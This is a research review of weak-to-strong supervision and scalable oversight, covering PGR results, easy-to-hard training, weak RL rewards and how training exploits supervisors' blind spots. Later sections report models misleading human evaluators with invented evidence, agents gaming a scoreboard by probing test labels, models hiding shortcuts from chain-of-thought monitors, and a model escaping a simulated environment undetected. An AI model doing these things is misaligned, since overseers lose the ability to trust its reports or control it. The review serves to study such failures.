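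As with the reasoning traces of very weak teachers, a positive PGR doesn't mean that training helped the student. On chess puzzles in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, some strong models fine-tuned on labels from very weak supervisors did worse than the same models without fine-tuning.

### GPT-4 with a much weaker supervisor

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PGR and the standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for half of a dataset, had it label the other half, and then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took millions of times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

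| Task | What the weak supervisor provided | PGR with plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests | Yes-or-no verdicts | Typically about 50% for GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 |
| Chess puzzles | The best move | Near 0% with the weakest supervisors, above 40% with supervisors closer to the student |
| Reward modeling for ChatGPT | Preferences between two responses | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

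The researchers' explanation for the language results is that the student already has a great deal of knowledge about grammar, science and everyday life, so the labels mainly need to indicate which question to answer rather than teach the task. In support of this, the largest models did about as well on many of the tests with five correctly labeled examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning.

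The reward modeling result is the most worrying, since that task is closest to how developers train chat models. The researchers don't know why the results were so much worse on this task. Further training on the text of the responses, without the preferences, raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the one that labeled its data, helped a lot in chess but made no difference to reward modeling.

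All of these labels are verdicts or preferences, except the chess moves, which are very short demonstrations. The experiments don't include worked solutions, error locations or repairs, and each task has only one kind of label, so we can't use them to judge whether demonstrations or corrections would suit a weak supervisor better. They don't even show that preferences are worse than verdicts, because the chat data differs from the language tests in many other ways.

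### Which mistakes the student copies

Suppose a supervisor mislabels 30% of a large set of yes-or-no questions. If the mistakes are random, they average out across similar questions, as they do across supervisors, so a student that always picks the more common answer is right every time.

Now suppose the supervisor is wrong about every question that contains a double negative, and these make up 30% of the set. All the labels in that group are wrong, so a student that fits them is wrong there too. The fine-tuning loss even favors this. With random mistakes, no student can get the average loss below

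−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61.

A student that learns the double-negative rule can bring the loss to zero. The easier a pattern of mistakes is to learn, the more the student gains by learning it.

The OpenAI team tested this with simple classifiers on science questions. In one version, the supervisor used some of the same features as the student, so the student could reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes and did hardly any better than it. In another, the team introduced the same number of errors by flipping labels at random, and the student became far more accurate than the labels it learned from.

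A more extreme test used full language models. The team ended each question with a remark giving the supervisor's verdict that the answer was correct or incorrect, which made the supervisor's labels trivial to copy. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%.

Students in the ordinary experiments also copied their supervisors' mistakes, especially when the supervisor was much weaker. They often improved at first and then got worse, sometimes before finishing one pass through the training data. On the language tests, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 points compared with training to the end. But finding that moment requires correct labels, which a supervisor in this position doesn't have.

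Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to human supervisors. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, misconceptions included, so they may predict a person's mistakes much more easily than a small model's. The paper acknowledges this, and also that its students' earlier training probably included examples of people solving similar tasks, which could make the right answers unusually easy to bring out. The image experiment partly addresses the second concern, because the newer vision model had not been trained on any labels before AlexNet's.

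### Letting the student overrule its labels

If the student already knows better than its supervisor, training could allow it to disagree. The OpenAI team did this with an auxiliary confidence loss, which trains the student toward a mixture of the weak label and its own current verdict:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × own verdict.

The student's own label is its prediction rounded to 0 or 1. For the largest students, the weight on this label, α, rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so the student has some time to learn what the task is before its own labels count for much.

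Suppose the supervisor assigns a 30% probability to an answer being right, and the student assigns 80%. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student's estimate down toward 30%. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 ≈ 0.83, so the student's estimate stays close to 80%.

With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tests from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly hurt the performance of smaller students. The method needs a rough estimate of how often each answer is correct to set the rounding threshold, which is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

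The confidence loss makes a confidently wrong student more confident, so it relies on the student's judgment being better than the supervisor's. This can fail. When Le and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on weak preference labels for the HelpSteer3 data, the model was 1.7 points more accurate than its supervisor with plain fine-tuning, but 2.1 points less accurate with the confidence loss.

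### Methods found by AI agents

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the weak-to-strong problem, each with a different rough starting direction. The supervisor model had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

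Many of the agents' ideas come down to working out which weak labels to believe. One of them estimates how often the supervisor is right about each kind of example, and combines this with the student's opinion before training. Suppose the supervisor prefers response A, and is right 60% of the time on pairs like this one. If the untrained student gives A only a 20% chance of being better, Bayes' rule gives

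P(A is better) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 27%.

The student then trains on 27% instead of the supervisor's label. This method had a PGR of 0.78. A much simpler method reached 0.68 by training first on the half of the labels the supervisor is most confident about, then on all of them.

The 0.97 is probably too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test. Some went further and kept whichever random seed scored best, or worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction and watching the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the team disqualified the cheating it detected, but picking the best of many honest attempts also inflates the score.

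Results on new tasks are more informative. The researchers applied two methods that the agents had developed on the chat data to judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. They allowed some retuning but no changes to the methods themselves. The better method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, though its code score was still about double that of the human-tuned methods. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

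The team also tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a set of preferences about helpfulness. (Anthropic's announcement calls this method the agents' most effective, but the technical post identifies it as the one that had scored 0.78.) The improvement was half a point, within the noise. Wen and colleagues say the untrained model's own preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked it only for a single letter, A or B, and suspect that letting it reason first would work better.

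One failed attempt with one method is weak evidence about the others, but it is consistent with the failure on code. These methods use the student's own knowledge to correct a weak supervisor, so they help little when the student lacks that knowledge too.

### Weak preferences on unfamiliar data

Most weak-to-strong experiments test the student on the same kind of data it learned from, but a developer needs the reward model to work on whatever the language model writes next. Le and colleagues therefore trained students on one set of preferences about helpfulness or harmlessness and tested them on other sets that covered the same quality but had different prompts and annotators.

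Students' gains over their supervisors on the original data poorly predicted their gains on other datasets. A Llama student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data was 3.1 points more accurate than its supervisor on that data, but no more accurate on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. A student trained on UltraFeedback, a set of preferences about helpfulness, beat its supervisor by 1.7 points on that data, 5.8 on HelpSteer3 and 0.6 on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

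Weak labels caused only a small part of the shortfall on unfamiliar data. Students trained with plain fine-tuning were on average 6.4 points below the ceiling there. About 5.2 of those points remained when the strong model learned from correct labels for the original data, so the weak labels account for a little over one point. In these experiments, a perfect supervisor would therefore have helped less than collecting preferences about a wider range of responses.

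Le and colleagues penalized the student for moving too far from its original internal representations of the responses. This cut the loss due to weak labels on unfamiliar data from 1.15 points to 0.23, but did not change the 5.2 points lost for other reasons.

### Choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits

If a student filters out some mistakes and copies others, the most accurate supervisor isn't necessarily the best teacher. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out exactly for a simple kind of student, which fits the labels as well as it can using a fixed set of features. Its error, measured as a mean square, is

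student's error = floor + the part of the supervisor's error that the features can express.

Suppose one supervisor has an error of 5, of which the student can express only 1, and another has an error of 3, all of which the student can express. The first supervisor is less accurate, but its student's error is 1 higher than it would be with correct labels, compared with 3 higher for the second supervisor's student.

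The same reasoning should apply at least roughly to people. A hurried expert who gets 25% of labels wrong at random may be a better teacher than a careful novice who gets only 10% wrong but always misjudges code that involves symbolic links.

Developers can't reliably identify the better supervisor by comparing supervisors' labels with each other. In one example from Li and Cai, two supervisors' labels fit two possible truths equally well. The best mixture gives the supervisors weights of 5/8 and 3/8 under one truth, and the reverse under the other. Developers couldn't determine which truth is correct from any amount of additional unlabeled data.

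A developer can use some correct labels to choose among several weak supervisors. Li and Cai prove that the number of labels needed depends on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, not on how large or complicated the student is. With five supervisors, there are at most four such differences. The choice might therefore require only a modest amount of an expert's time, even if the expert couldn't label a whole training set.

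These proofs cover students whose predictions change in proportion to their labels. Predictions don't change that way when a whole language model is fine-tuned, so the exact formulas don't apply there.

### Imitation and step scoring on easier problems

In the methods so far, a supervisor labels tasks that are too hard for them. The alternative is to collect labels only on tasks the supervisor can label reliably, so the labels can all be correct but don't cover the hard tasks.

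Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this on competition problems from MATH, which have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. The models had solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3. For levels 4 and 5 they had only the questions. To see how far imitation carries over, the researchers compared models that imitated solutions at all levels with models that imitated only the easier ones. These are their scores on 500 test problems of every level, with one attempt at each:

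| Model size and source of solutions | All levels | Levels 1–3 only |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 | 20.6% | 19.8% |
| 7 billion parameters, ChatGPT | 31.4% | 30.0% |
| 34 billion parameters, GPT-4 | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| 34 billion parameters, ChatGPT | 35.4% | 32.2% |

Leaving out the hard solutions lowered scores by 0.8 to 3.2 points. The drop was greatest for the larger model with the better solutions, presumably because it had the most to learn from hard ones.

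The researchers' main idea was to train a process reward model on the easier problems and let it score steps in solutions to the harder ones. A step in a hard problem is often an ordinary piece of algebra, and a scorer that has learned to check algebra may not need to know how hard the whole problem is. They then used reinforcement learning to train the 7-billion-parameter model against these scores:

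| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Imitation, all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on levels 1–3, final answers only | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on all levels, with the easy-trained step scorer | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

(The paper gives the model that imitated only easier solutions 30.0% in one table and 28.8% in another.)

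Reinforcement learning with a scorer trained only on easier problems beat imitation of solutions to problems at every level, by 2.6 points overall and 2.3 points on the hard problems. It also beat the best earlier result for reinforcement learning on problems at all levels, 33.0%.

The details make this result less impressive. The test has about 260 hard problems, so the difference between 16.0% and 13.7% is about six problems. Compared with the model that had imitated only easier solutions, reinforcement learning added nearly ten points on levels 1 to 3, which the supervision already covered, but only about three more correct answers on levels 4 and 5.

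The researchers also chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on problems from all five levels, which requires answers to hard problems. The step labels used to reach the 34.0% came from an automatic method that uses an answer key, not from people.

The scorer was more clearly useful for choosing among finished solutions. The researchers had a model write many solutions to each problem, then weighted each solution's vote by its score. If three solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.2 each, while one solution gives 15 and scores 0.9, the weighted vote goes to 15. With 1,024 solutions per problem, this method brought the 34-billion-parameter model to 52.5%, compared with 46.0% from taking the most common of 256 answers. The advantage over ordinary voting was larger on harder problems, as we'd hope if the scorer's skill carries over.

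The result was similar in programming, where a scorer trained on introductory problems judged only whole programs. When it chose the best of 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model, its choices solved 10.7% of interview-level problems. A model trained to imitate solutions at every difficulty level solved 5.0% with a single attempt each, so part of the scorer's advantage comes from the extra attempts. On the hardest problems, the scorer found working programs for only three out of 100.

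### Why plain fine-tuning on easy data also did well

Sun and colleagues motivate their method with earlier findings that imitating easy solutions often doesn't carry over to hard problems. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, came to a much more optimistic conclusion about plain training. They measured how well models answered hard questions after training on easy ones, on hard ones or on nothing:

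supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained).

This measure resembles performance gap recovered (PGR), but its baseline is the untrained strong model rather than a weak supervisor, so a positive score means that training helped. Training on easy data usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. The tests included school and college science, trivia questions that require combining several facts, and arithmetic word problems. Measures of difficulty included school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps.

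When the prompt contained a few eighth-grade science questions with answers, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model recovered 74% of the gap on college questions. With third-grade questions, it recovered 57%.

The two studies' results agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. If we use Sun and colleagues' scores with a few worked examples in the prompt as the baseline, imitating ChatGPT's easier solutions recovered 91% of the gap for the smaller model and 78% for the larger one, in the same range as Hase and colleagues' results.

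The studies differ mainly in what they compare easy data with. Hase and colleagues count learning from easy data as a success if the model does as well as one that learned from hard data in the same way. They used at most ten examples in a prompt, or 160 for most of their fine-tuning. Such small samples can bring out what a model already knows but can't teach it much, so hard examples have little chance of helping more than easy ones. Sun and colleagues had thousands of solutions and wanted a method that would do better than imitation at any level.

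A model can also have high recovery but low accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model that imitated solutions at every difficulty level solved only 13.7% of the hard MATH problems, so another model could reach full recovery by matching it and still fail most of those problems.

Training on easy data looks most useful when a supervisor is much less reliable on hard tasks. Hase and colleagues added random mistakes to the labels for easy and hard questions, at twice the rate for the hard ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions than training on hard ones did. It also usually gave better results when hard labels cost twice as much to collect. A supervisor's real mistakes on hard tasks are probably worse than random ones, which strengthens the case for training on easy tasks.

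In the chess experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, training on easy puzzles made models better on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than untrained models and sometimes slightly worse. People could also answer every hard question in these studies, since the researchers needed correct answers for the test.

Easy labels can also fit more than one rule. For example, correct verdicts on the obvious paths for the file function fit both a rule that works out where each file really is and a rule that only checks how the path starts. No number of equally easy examples will distinguish the two, so which one the model learns depends on its earlier training. In the same way, "correct" and "looks correct to the supervisor" give the same labels on tasks the supervisor fully understands, and differ only on harder ones.

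### Weak rewards after reasoning traces

A supervisor's verdicts can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own solutions. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how inaccurate the rewards can be before this stops working. For a chosen share of the problems, they replaced the correct answer with the model's most common wrong answer, so that training rewarded that mistake.

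Most models did nearly as well with up to 30% of the training answers wrong as with all of them correct. Qwen models kept improving at mathematics and science even with 70% wrong. Once half of the answers were wrong, Llama models did clearly worse in those subjects, as did Qwen models on unfamiliar graph puzzles.

With 70% of the answers wrong, sound reasoning earns a reward on only 30% of the problems, so it's odd that any model improved. The models may have improved because each wrong answer rewards a different mistake, while the correct answers all reward the same sound methods. A less encouraging possibility is that the rewards hardly mattered. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes did as well as correct ones, which suggests that the training was bringing out skills the model already had.

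The models that failed reached high rewards quickly. With eight correctly labeled problems, a Qwen model specialized in mathematics took about 300 training steps to reach its highest reward, and its score on MATH problems rose by 30 points. A Llama model took 55 steps and gained 11 points. Its written reasoning often didn't support its answers, even when the answers were right, so it seems to have memorized them instead of learning how to find them.

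Rahman and colleagues then tried to repair a Llama model with 3 billion parameters before reinforcement learning began. They fine-tuned it on 43,500 mathematics problems, either with full reasoning traces or with only the final solutions. In some versions they first trained it on a large amount of additional mathematical text. The table shows how much reinforcement learning then improved each version under three kinds of weak reward. The majority-vote reward uses no answer key, and pays the model for agreeing with its own most common answer:

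| Preparation | Eight problems | Majority vote | 70% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final solutions | None | None | None |
| Reasoning traces | Modest | Modest | None |
| Mathematical text, then final solutions | None | None | Modest |
| Mathematical text, then reasoning traces | Largest | Largest | Largest |

Reasoning traces were therefore necessary for learning from very few problems or from majority votes, and with wrong answers they also helped most. But when 70% of the answers were wrong, the model needed the mathematical text as well. Llama's standard instruction-tuned version, which had already had a lot of general-purpose training, didn't improve under any of the three rewards.

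There is good reason to train a model on demonstrations that show the reasoning before training it on verdicts of doubtful quality, because without the demonstrations even correct verdicts may only teach it to memorize. This also suggests that when training on weak verdicts fails, a developer may gain more from better demonstrations than from more verdicts.

However, the traces all ended in correct answers, and a supervisor who can't do a task can't provide such traces for it. The researchers also used an answer key to pick training problems that the model solved sometimes but not always. A supervisor could avoid the first difficulty by writing traces for easier problems and saving the weak verdicts for the hard ones. Sun and colleagues came close to this when they started reinforcement learning from a model that had imitated solutions to easier problems, but they had trained their step scorer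 on accurate labels. An experiment with traces for easier problems and unreliable verdicts on hard ones would match a human supervisor's position much more closely.

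## When training exploits what supervisors miss

The share of mistakes a supervisor catches can fall even if the supervisor's skill stays the same. Training removes the mistakes the supervisor notices, so a growing share of those left are ones the supervisor misses. Reinforcement learning can also produce convincing mistakes that the model didn't make before.

### Filtering out the obvious mistakes

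Suppose a model writes 100 outputs. The supervisor flags 90% of obvious mistakes and 20% of subtle ones, and never flags a right output:

| | Written | Flagged | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Obvious mistake | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Subtle mistake | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The supervisor catches 20 of the 30 mistakes, or 67%. Keeping only the unflagged outputs cuts the share of wrong ones from 30% to 12.5%, which is a real improvement. But eight of the ten remaining mistakes are subtle. If a model trains on the kept outputs and reproduces the same mix, the supervisor will catch only

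(2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.2) / 10 = 34%

of its mistakes. Subtle mistakes still make up 10% of the outputs, as they did at the start.

The new model also looks better than it is. The supervisor now flags about 4 outputs in 100, down from 20. A developer who still assumes the old catch rate of 67% would conclude that about 6% of outputs are wrong, half the true figure.

Still, each round of filtering improves the mix of outputs, though by less than the round before, as long as the supervisor passes right outputs more often than subtly wrong ones.

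### When a convincing mistake earns more than a real attempt

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the supervisor approves, and the supervisor in the example approves 10% of obvious mistakes and 80% of subtle ones. A model that can't solve a problem can therefore earn much more reward by making its mistake harder to see. If all 20 obvious mistakes become subtle, approvals rise from 80 to 94 out of 100. The model is still wrong 30 times, and the supervisor catches only 20% of those mistakes.

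Training can even drive out right answers. Suppose the model can make a real attempt, which is right with probability *s* and otherwise obviously wrong, or write a polished answer that is always subtly wrong. The real attempt wins approval with probability *s* + 0.1(1 − *s*), and the polished answer with probability 0.8. The real attempt therefore earns more only if

*s* > (0.8 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.78.

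Approval favors the polished wrong answer on any problem that the model solves less than 78% of the time, which includes most problems we'd call hard. If the supervisor caught half of the subtle mistakes, perhaps with the help of AI-written critiques, that threshold would fall to 44%.

Training can exploit what supervisors miss even if the model has no intention to deceive. This happens when the model produces convincing wrong answers and training makes them more probable.

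### An experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people. They used two tasks with known answers, so they could compare people's approval with correctness. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question from QuALITY and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote solutions to algorithmic problems from APPS, which have an average of 34 tests each.

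The researchers began with 7-billion-parameter models that had learned each task by imitation, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such stories, and the other from preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Instead, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63).

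The evaluators for the reading task were 35 native English speakers hired online, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They had three minutes per question and could consult the story. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

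| | Reading, rewards from verdicts | Reading, rewards from preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs they approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. In the first, evaluators ended up choosing the wrong one of the two answers more than half the time. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

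The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but the outputs had changed. Before reinforcement learning, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterward its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

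After training, the programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first of these tests, while those from the trained model could pass all of them. In one pair of programs, only the later version passed the evaluator's tests, even though it passed just 26.8% of the full test set and the earlier version passed 58.3%.

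As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on true correctness. These models did improve at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### Objections and later evidence

Evaluators had only three minutes to check an argument about a 5,000-token story, and they used all of that time. They would probably have made fewer mistakes with more. The time limit is still a reasonable way to imitate supervision that can't be thorough, although a supervisor who lacks the necessary knowledge, unlike a hurried reader, may not know what to check next.

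The programming reward is a more serious weakness. It gives full marks to any program that passes two easy tests, so the model gains nothing by handling difficult cases. This design is part of the reason correctness didn't improve. The researchers had good evidence that the reward resembled their evaluators' judgment, but a developer with 34 tests per problem would have little reason to train on only two.

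In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of its result by making the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims.

A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, says Wen maintains that the setup was realistic, but doubts that it was. Another reader asked an AI model to search the code and reports that it found truncated inputs, but the reader hadn't checked this. If the reading model didn't see the whole story, it often couldn't have found the right answer, and its main remaining way to earn reward would have been to sound convincing.

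The failed replication covers only one experiment, but it is a good reason not to rely on the size of the effects. It weakens the general argument much less. Chandna and colleagues state that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and that this has happened in real products.

The best-known case is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Lambert describes a user who told the model that they felt like a god and a prophet, and the model replied that this was incredibly powerful. The people giving feedback may have liked flattery rather than overlooked a mistake, so this is a slightly different failure. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes when a bias in preference data skews the reward and then changes the model's behavior.

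Another limitation of the original study is that it used small models. Stronger models solve more problems properly, so they have fewer chances to make convincing mistakes, but their mistakes can also be harder to see. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheats on tasks. An automated grader flagged several attempts, but after skimming the model's explanations, peralice thought the grader had a bug. A closer look showed that the numbers in the explanations differed slightly from those in the code, and that the difference mattered. The persuasive explanations had nearly led peralice to overrule a correct error flag.

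### A penalty on written reasoning

Error flags can also teach a model to hide what the supervisor objects to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accidental example at Google. A penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task as intended, also affected the reasoning a model wrote before answering. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

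A passage from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shows that the 61% refers to words associated with shortcuts. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 89 of them mentioned, there would be 126 at the end, 80 of them mentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while a developer who counted only suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

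Google also examined a similar run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change in the other run. But this was a small run and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not hold for larger runs.

The result fits the general pattern that penalizing a mistake in training shifts probability to the alternatives. A model that writes "I'll just hard-code the expected output" and then does so can avoid the penalty by solving the problem or, much more easily, by leaving out the sentence.

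### Fewer steps to flag

Models can also stop showing their work even when training does not penalize that work. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

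In one of the institute's tests, models must solve mathematics problems without writing any steps. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models tested earlier.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a broader set of tasks and reaches a similar figure, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. ("CoT" means chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out.) The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the tasks. The same researchers, using data up to April 2026, had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

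If a model that used to write out 20 steps for a problem now gives only the answer, a supervisor can no longer check each step for mistakes, and a process reward model can no longer score each step. In mathematics, developers can get around this by asking for a full proof as part of the answer, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. Losing the written steps matters more for agents that carry out long series of actions, since an action can look harmless when nobody knows the reason for it.

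The institute also told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models do this better than earlier ones, though they still struggle to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that the models were following explicit instructions, and the institute gives no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

Supervision doesn't seem to be the only cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models get better at reasoning without writing anything down as their pretraining improves, and that reinforcement learning can make them better at controlling what they write. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says that Astra's tendency to write out less of its reasoning was unintentional.

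The earlier *Monitoring Monitorability* was more reassuring, finding that reinforcement learning didn't materially reduce how well monitors could follow a model, even at the largest scale then in use. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the newer study measures abilities that would help a model avoid monitoring, and these are imperfect indicators of whether monitoring fails.

### How each signal responds to the pressure

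Pairwise preferences have the same problem. Suppose the supervisor from the example compares two outputs, prefers the one in which they see no mistake, and chooses at random if they see no difference. They will prefer a right output to a subtly wrong one 60% of the time, but a subtly wrong output to an obviously wrong one 85% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, making an obvious mistake subtle raises an output's score by about 1.7 points, while fixing a subtle mistake raises it by only 0.4. A reward model trained on these choices would increase the reward more than four times as much for hiding a mistake as for removing it.

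When developers use error flags only as penalties, training doesn't directly reward mistakes the supervisor missed, though it can still make them more likely. If a supervisor's repair removes an obvious mistake but leaves a subtle one, training the model to prefer the repaired version to the original gives it no information about the subtle mistake, because both versions contain it. Training the model to imitate the repair teaches it the subtle mistake, but no more strongly than the rest of the text.

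Imitation mostly doesn't push a model toward mistakes that fool the supervisor, because it rewards such a mistake only if the demonstrations already contain it. For example, in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, when models trained only by imitation wrote incorrect programs, those programs usually failed an evaluator's first test.

This protection disappears if the model imitates its own approved outputs, because approval then selects for subtle mistakes, as in the first example. Developers also need to know what is in the demonstrations. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on examples of gaming a task in ways that did minor harm. Afterwards, the model gamed 78% of tasks in ways that did serious harm, up from 28%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

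Checking every answer may not be enough. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* reports that a model learned to game tests even though its training labels were correct. About a third of the reasoning traces stated an intention to pass the tests, which checking the final answer wouldn't reveal.

### Fresh labels and limited optimization

One remedy is to keep collecting labels on the current model's outputs. A reward model trained on old outputs has seen few of the current model's mistakes, so it may score them inaccurately even when a person would notice them at once. In experiments by Ye and Benton, periodic new expert evaluations kept the student from exploiting an outdated grader.

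However, fresh labels only realign the reward model with the supervisor's judgment. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators reviewed the new model's outputs and approved between 48% and 70% of the wrong ones. Training on those verdicts would have rewarded the same mistakes again.

Developers can also limit how hard they optimize against a supervisor's judgment. Suppose a trick for fooling the supervisor appears once in 10,000 outputs. If the model writes 64 answers and a reward model picks the best, there is a 0.6% chance that any of the answers contains the trick. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can make the trick a little more common after each success until the model uses it all the time.

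*CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, tested this with a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating on programming tasks. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved models, as long as there was little optimization. With more optimization, the models learned to write reasoning that hid their intent, according to thezvi in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

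It is hard to know when to stop training, because approval keeps rising after quality has stopped improving. Penalties for moving too far from the starting model slow the process, but Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argue that they aren't a reliable safeguard.

### Keeping some checks out of training

If a flag never affects the reward, the model has no reason to avoid triggering it, so the flag can continue to show when something is going wrong. *The Most Forbidden Technique* recommends keeping all methods for detecting misbehavior out of the reward. Google cites the penalty it applied by accident as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning.

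Monitoring works only if there is something to detect. In *CoT Monitoring*, reading the reasoning was far more effective than looking only at actions and outputs, and the weaker GPT-4o could monitor the stronger o3-mini. Monitors that see only actions do less well. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the institute's easiest simulated environment, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off got out undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try.

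Supervisors could also look for signals inside the model, but results so far are mixed. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had been almost perfect at finding flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but the method did little better than chance on their model. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models game their rewards, and probes that detect it. The results may differ because a model that deliberately takes a shortcut represents that fact internally, whereas one that has only picked up a convincing style may not represent its answer as wrong.

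Developers will still want to act on what they measure, which brings back some of the pressure. Choosing the training run that the monitor flags least out of eight uses at most three bits of information from the monitor, far less than a reward applied to thousands of outputs. Repeatedly changing the training until the monitor stops flagging problems uses much more information than choosing a run once.

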